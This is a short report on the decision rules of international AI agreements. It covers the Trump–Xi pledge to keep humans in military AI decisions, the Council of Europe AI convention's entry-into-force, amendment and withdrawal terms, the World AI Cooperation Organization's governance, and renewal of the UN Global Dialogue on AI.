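Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The talks have produced no public treaty text, so there is no rule on voting or extension to assess.

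One official AI treaty, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), does contain decision rules. It commits its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe, so it can take effect without either leading AI state. An amendment needs approval from the Council's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party. A party can leave on about three months' notice, without giving a reason.

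The convention has no end date and therefore no rule for extension. It sets no limit on training, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. Governments could accept a veto for every party fairly easily because the treaty requires little of the states that lead in AI.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement makes a Council its decision-making body. SESEC reports that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance when it launched. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention voting. The United States is not a member. The organisation's priorities are training people, sharing technology and supporting the United Nations, so its Council may never have to decide on a limit that China dislikes.

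The United Nations may decide sooner whether to extend an existing AI forum. The General Assembly gave its scientific panel on AI a three-year term, but it mandated only one more session of its Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The dialogue will then end unless the Assembly renews it, and neither the United States nor China can veto a renewal.
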